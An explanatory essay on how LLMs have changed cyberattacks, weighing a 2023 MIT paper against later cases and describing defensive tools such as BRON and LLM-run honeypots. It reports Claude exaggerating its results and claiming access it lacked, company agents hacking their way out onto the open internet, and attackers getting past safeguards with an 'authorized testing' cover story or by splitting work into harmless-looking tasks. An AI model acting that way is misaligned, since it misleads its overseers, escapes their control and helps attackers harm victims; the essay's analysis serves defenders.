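In 2023 Moskal, O'Reilly and colleagues argued that LLMs had lowered the barrier to entry for criminals. Their simple agent set up more complex attacks than script kiddies usually run. They illustrated the argument with a chart, not based on data, of attacker competence against the strength of defenses. In the chart, an LLM lets an attacker of the same competence hit better-defended systems until the defenders adapt.

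The group thought attacks still required skill. Much of the work had moved from "figuring out what to do" to telling an LLM how to figure it out, which also took skill. The group also pictured programmers copying its design, which seems to leave out script kiddies, but people can download an agent like any other tool. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), several recent operations ran on PentAGI or similar public frameworks, which supply most of the code needed to run an attack with LLM agents.

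The security expert Bruce Schneier described the same change in July 2026 in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*. He wrote that LLMs widen the gap between what people know and what they can do, which script kiddies' tools had already opened. He also raised a worry that is missing from the MIT paper, that people who skip long professional training miss the code of ethics it teaches.

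A case from 2025 appears at first to fit the prediction. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a lone criminal who used Claude Code, a coding agent, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organizations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped steal passwords, and analyzed the victims' financial records to set ransom demands, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 or more.

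This attacker was probably not a novice, though. They had given Claude a file of preferred methods for each stage of an attack, and Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated. (The file also claimed that the work was authorized security testing, much like the cover story in Moskal's demonstration.) The case is good evidence that one person can now do the work of a team, but weak evidence about what beginners can do. The same report has a clearer example of low-skilled people relying on Claude, though not for hacking. North Korean workers used it to get and keep remote programming jobs, and they appeared unable to do basic technical tasks without it.

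*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers many more attackers, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The riskiest attackers stood out for using the model inside a victim's network and, in the most extreme case, for building software around it to link the stages of an attack. This fits the 2023 claim that skill would move toward directing a model. But the score measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack worked, so it can't show that weak attackers are beating stronger defenses.

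Anthropic's September report comes closer to showing this. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, working alone and using stolen access to Claude, got into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. Claude helped them exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. It isn't clear how much they could have done without Claude.

Most attacks in the report relied on stolen passwords, exposed services, phishing and unpatched devices. Anthropic points out that cheap automated labor makes it worthwhile to attack targets that previously weren't. So far, then, the evidence that automation lets each attacker hit more victims is stronger than the evidence that it lets attackers hit better-defended ones.

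Some experts think familiar precautions can largely contain the danger. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, quotes Matt Hartman, a former official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who wants AI companies to monitor their agents, restrict what they can do and watch for odd behavior. He and the other experts are mainly answering predictions that AI will take over the internet or wipe out humanity. Rejecting those predictions is consistent with everything in the 2023 paper.

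Established defenses have a good chance of working against familiar attacks. Schneier notes that when the security agencies of five English-speaking countries warned about AI in mid-2026, they gave the standard advice more urgently. But experts have given this advice for decades, and attackers still find plenty of organizations that haven't followed it.

### State-backed attackers

In their 2023 paper, Moskal and colleagues could "only speculate" about how the strongest attackers, organized criminals and state groups, would change, if at all. They suggested that these groups might not change much, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden can't risk many failed commands and might use an LLM only as a reference.

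In a talk published by MIT CSAIL Alliances, Moskal said there was no evidence that LLMs would help a state actor's campaigns. He said they would save skilled people time on code and routine work but were not yet producing new zero-day exploits. He also expected much more sophisticated campaigns within about a year.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People set the objectives, and the attackers' software divided the rest into small jobs that each looked like ordinary security work.

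Most of the tools were familiar open-source ones, according to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*. Claude also exaggerated its results, claiming access it didn't have and treating public information as a discovery. People therefore had to check its work, which slowed the campaign.

The state group got the kind of help that Moskal had acknowledged, but on such a scale that his "no evidence" claim is now out of date. However, the 80 to 90% figure is a share of the total work and doesn't reflect how important each task was. Choosing whom to spy on is important but takes little time compared with scanning their networks.

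Moskal's point about zero-days also holds less well now. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that used Claude to search security products and network devices for unknown flaws around the clock. One workflow turned up more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in its own lab. Two of the group's members were undergraduates, and Anthropic doesn't say that a state employed any of them. If students can do this, the most advanced tools are no longer a reliable sign that a state is behind an attack, and attackers at the top of O'Reilly's competence spectrum become harder to recognize.

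### Agents that consult a model during an attack

O'Reilly told Woods in July 2025 that worries about AI agents in cybersecurity were legitimate. But she thought it "highly unlikely" that attackers would place autonomous agents in a network or device and have them query an LLM from there, because a defender would notice the queries. She expected attackers to use generative AI beforehand, to prepare attacks faster, more accurately and in greater volume.

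Her argument doesn't apply to an agent that runs on the attacker's own computer. The agent calls the LLM from there, and the victim receives only the resulting commands. ALFA's 2023 agent worked this way, and so did the agents used by the extortionist and the Chinese group. Irregular adds that the commands can look like those of a busy engineer inside the company. These attacks are consistent with what O'Reilly said, but they show that attackers have little need to take the risk she described.

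Her argument is stronger for malware that calls a remote model from the victim's machine. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) agree in *Living Off the LLM* that defenders can block such calls, but they built a small demonstration to show that malware can avoid making them by using a model already installed on the device. Google's threat researchers have reported attackers using AI in adaptive malware, so the danger isn't purely hypothetical. The Anthropic cases provide little evidence of how often defenders would catch such malware. It would presumably be harder to spot in a company whose own software calls LLMs all day.

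O'Reilly's view of preparation was right for most attackers. Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the banned accounts had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to another inside a network. But those accounts had higher risk scores on average. In the second half of the year, attackers used Claude somewhat less for building tools and more for tasks such as listing the accounts on a system they had entered.

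In most of the operations featured in Anthropic's September 2026 report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself. These cases show that the gains from AI extend well beyond preparation, but Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they may not represent how most attackers now work.

### An arms race with fewer people in it

Moskal and colleagues warned in 2023 that autonomous, adaptive agents might emerge and that the arms race could continue with less human intervention. They called such scenarios "rather scary" and noted that others had proposed regulating generative AI or even imposing a moratorium on it.

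One part of that race now runs with very little human help. Anthropic describes a group, apparently working for Russian intelligence, whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware. When a product did, the agents changed the malware, rebuilt it and retested it until nothing flagged it. People stepped in mainly to adjust the workflow. The procedure resembles the evolutionary search in ALFA's simulations, but it scores each version by whether a real security product detects it. A new detection rule may therefore gain defenders much less time than before.

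Across the September cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to make money from it. A person directed every step of some of the most serious break-ins. Autonomy makes attacks cheaper and more numerous, but it doesn't by itself make each one more harmful.

Another concern is whether AI companies can contain their own agents. In September 2026 Johnson reported that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others had hacked their way onto the open internet in the preceding months. Hartman thinks companies can manage such behavior, though the controls will reduce capability and speed somewhat. Anyone who uses agents for threat testing faces a similar trade-off, because the freedom that lets an agent find unexpected weaknesses may also let it leave the test network.

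### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

As its designers acknowledge, the 2023 agent can help criminals as well as owners find weaknesses in a network. An LLM can also help owners fix them. The outcome then depends on how quickly each side improves, which Moskal and colleagues identified as the key thing to predict.

In his talk, Moskal said one reason defense was behind was that defenders had written down less of what they do. LLMs could read logs and suggest countermeasures, but they had less material to draw on for defense than for attack. Attack techniques are described in MITRE ATT&CK and many tutorials, while defensive procedures are often known only to company or military staff, or recorded in documents that their employers keep private. Moskal had begun asking people how an entry-level security analyst works so that he could turn the answers into steps for an LLM.

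That explanation is encouraging, since people can write procedures down. But it covers only one of many differences between the two sides. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict, and asked how AI might affect each. For example, an attacker needs only one success and can choose when to strike, while a defender controls the layout of the network and can watch what happens on it. Lohn found no single answer, because AI would strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged.

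The answer also depends on the defender, because large firms can pay for staff to watch their networks day and night and small ones can't. The 2023 paper's condition, "until the defense coevolves", might take a few weeks to meet at a major bank and years at a small clinic. Guru and colleagues, who work for a company that sells capable AI, expect such AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. Their data on attackers isn't enough to test that forecast.

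### O'Reilly's advice to companies

O'Reilly's main advice is to think like an attacker. She compares cyberattacks to bank robberies. A bank can spend heavily on better locks and bulletproof glass and still lose its money to someone who steals the password for an electronic transfer. Defending only against known attacks leaves a company vulnerable to an attacker who changes strategy.

After a breach, she also wants companies to share what happened, in a private and safe setting. That is when they least want to talk, but pooled accounts help researchers model attackers' strategies and predict attackers' next moves. Irregular gives another reason for sharing, which is that a careful attacker can spread a campaign across several AI providers so that each sees only a few harmless-looking requests.

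She also recommends adapting quickly, because the technology is changing "underneath our very feet," and her group sees practice as one way to do so. In an October interview, Mokslo Lietuva's *Dr. Una-May O'Reilly from MIT*, she describes testing systems in advance by thinking like the attacker. Moskal wanted to go further and pit an LLM-assisted red team against an LLM-assisted blue team, with both evolving during the exercise. The advice is sensible, but the group has not published evidence that companies that follow it have fewer breaches.

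### BRON and chains of weaknesses

Thinking like an attacker takes a lot of information, and ALFA has spent about ten years organizing it. Public catalogues list attackers' techniques, common kinds of programming weakness, flaws in specific products, and defensive measures. O'Reilly recalls that the catalogues were so poorly linked that a researcher had to keep many windows open and soon got lost. Her group combined them into BRON, an open-access graph database in which entries are points and the links between them are lines.

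ALFA Group's *Lab Overview* stresses that users can follow the links in both directions. A company can start with a product it owns, look up its known flaws, and then find the kinds of attack that exploit them. An investigator can start with a technique that a criminal group favors and work back to the products at risk. This helps defenders work out the plan behind the activity in their logs.

BRON used to require queries in a database language. O'Reilly says the group has now connected it to an LLM, so people can ask questions in English and the LLM writes the query. The LLM can also help them explore and interpret the results.

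The group is also combining BRON and generative AI with classical AI planning to show how an attacker could chain exploits through a network. A classical planner has a list of possible actions, each with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes, and searches for a sequence that leads from the starting point to the goal. For example, a flaw in a web server might let an attacker read a stored password, and that password might open a customer database. Neither problem may look urgent on its own, but the planner can show that together they lead to the data. The company can then break the chain at whichever point is easiest to fix.

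BRON can only contain what its sources record. Guru and colleagues point out that MITRE ATT&CK has no entries for an AI agent coordinating a whole attack or changing course by itself, the behaviors they consider most dangerous. An LLM can also misread good information. When Moskal's team gave models a set of articles about a breach and asked who was responsible, an irrelevant article about North Korea led a model to answer North Korea, even though the other articles attributed the breach to Qatar.

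### Decoys that an LLM makes up

Moskal's favorite defensive idea is a decoy computer, or honeypot, simulated by an LLM. When an intruder breaks in and types commands, the LLM responds as if it were the machine, making up folders, files and sensitive-looking data for as long as the intruder keeps looking. An ordinary honeypot, like those in ALFA's earlier simulations, contains only what someone put there. The longer the intruder explores the decoy, the less time they spend on the real network.

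Moskal reported no tests of the decoy idea and joked that nobody likes to fund it. It may be more useful now than when he proposed it, because the intruder is increasingly likely to be an LLM too. The Claude agent in the 2025 espionage campaign mistook public information for valuable finds, and a model that makes this mistake might be easy to fool with invented files. A stronger model might notice inconsistencies between the decoy's answers, so the decoy would have to keep a record of everything it had made up.
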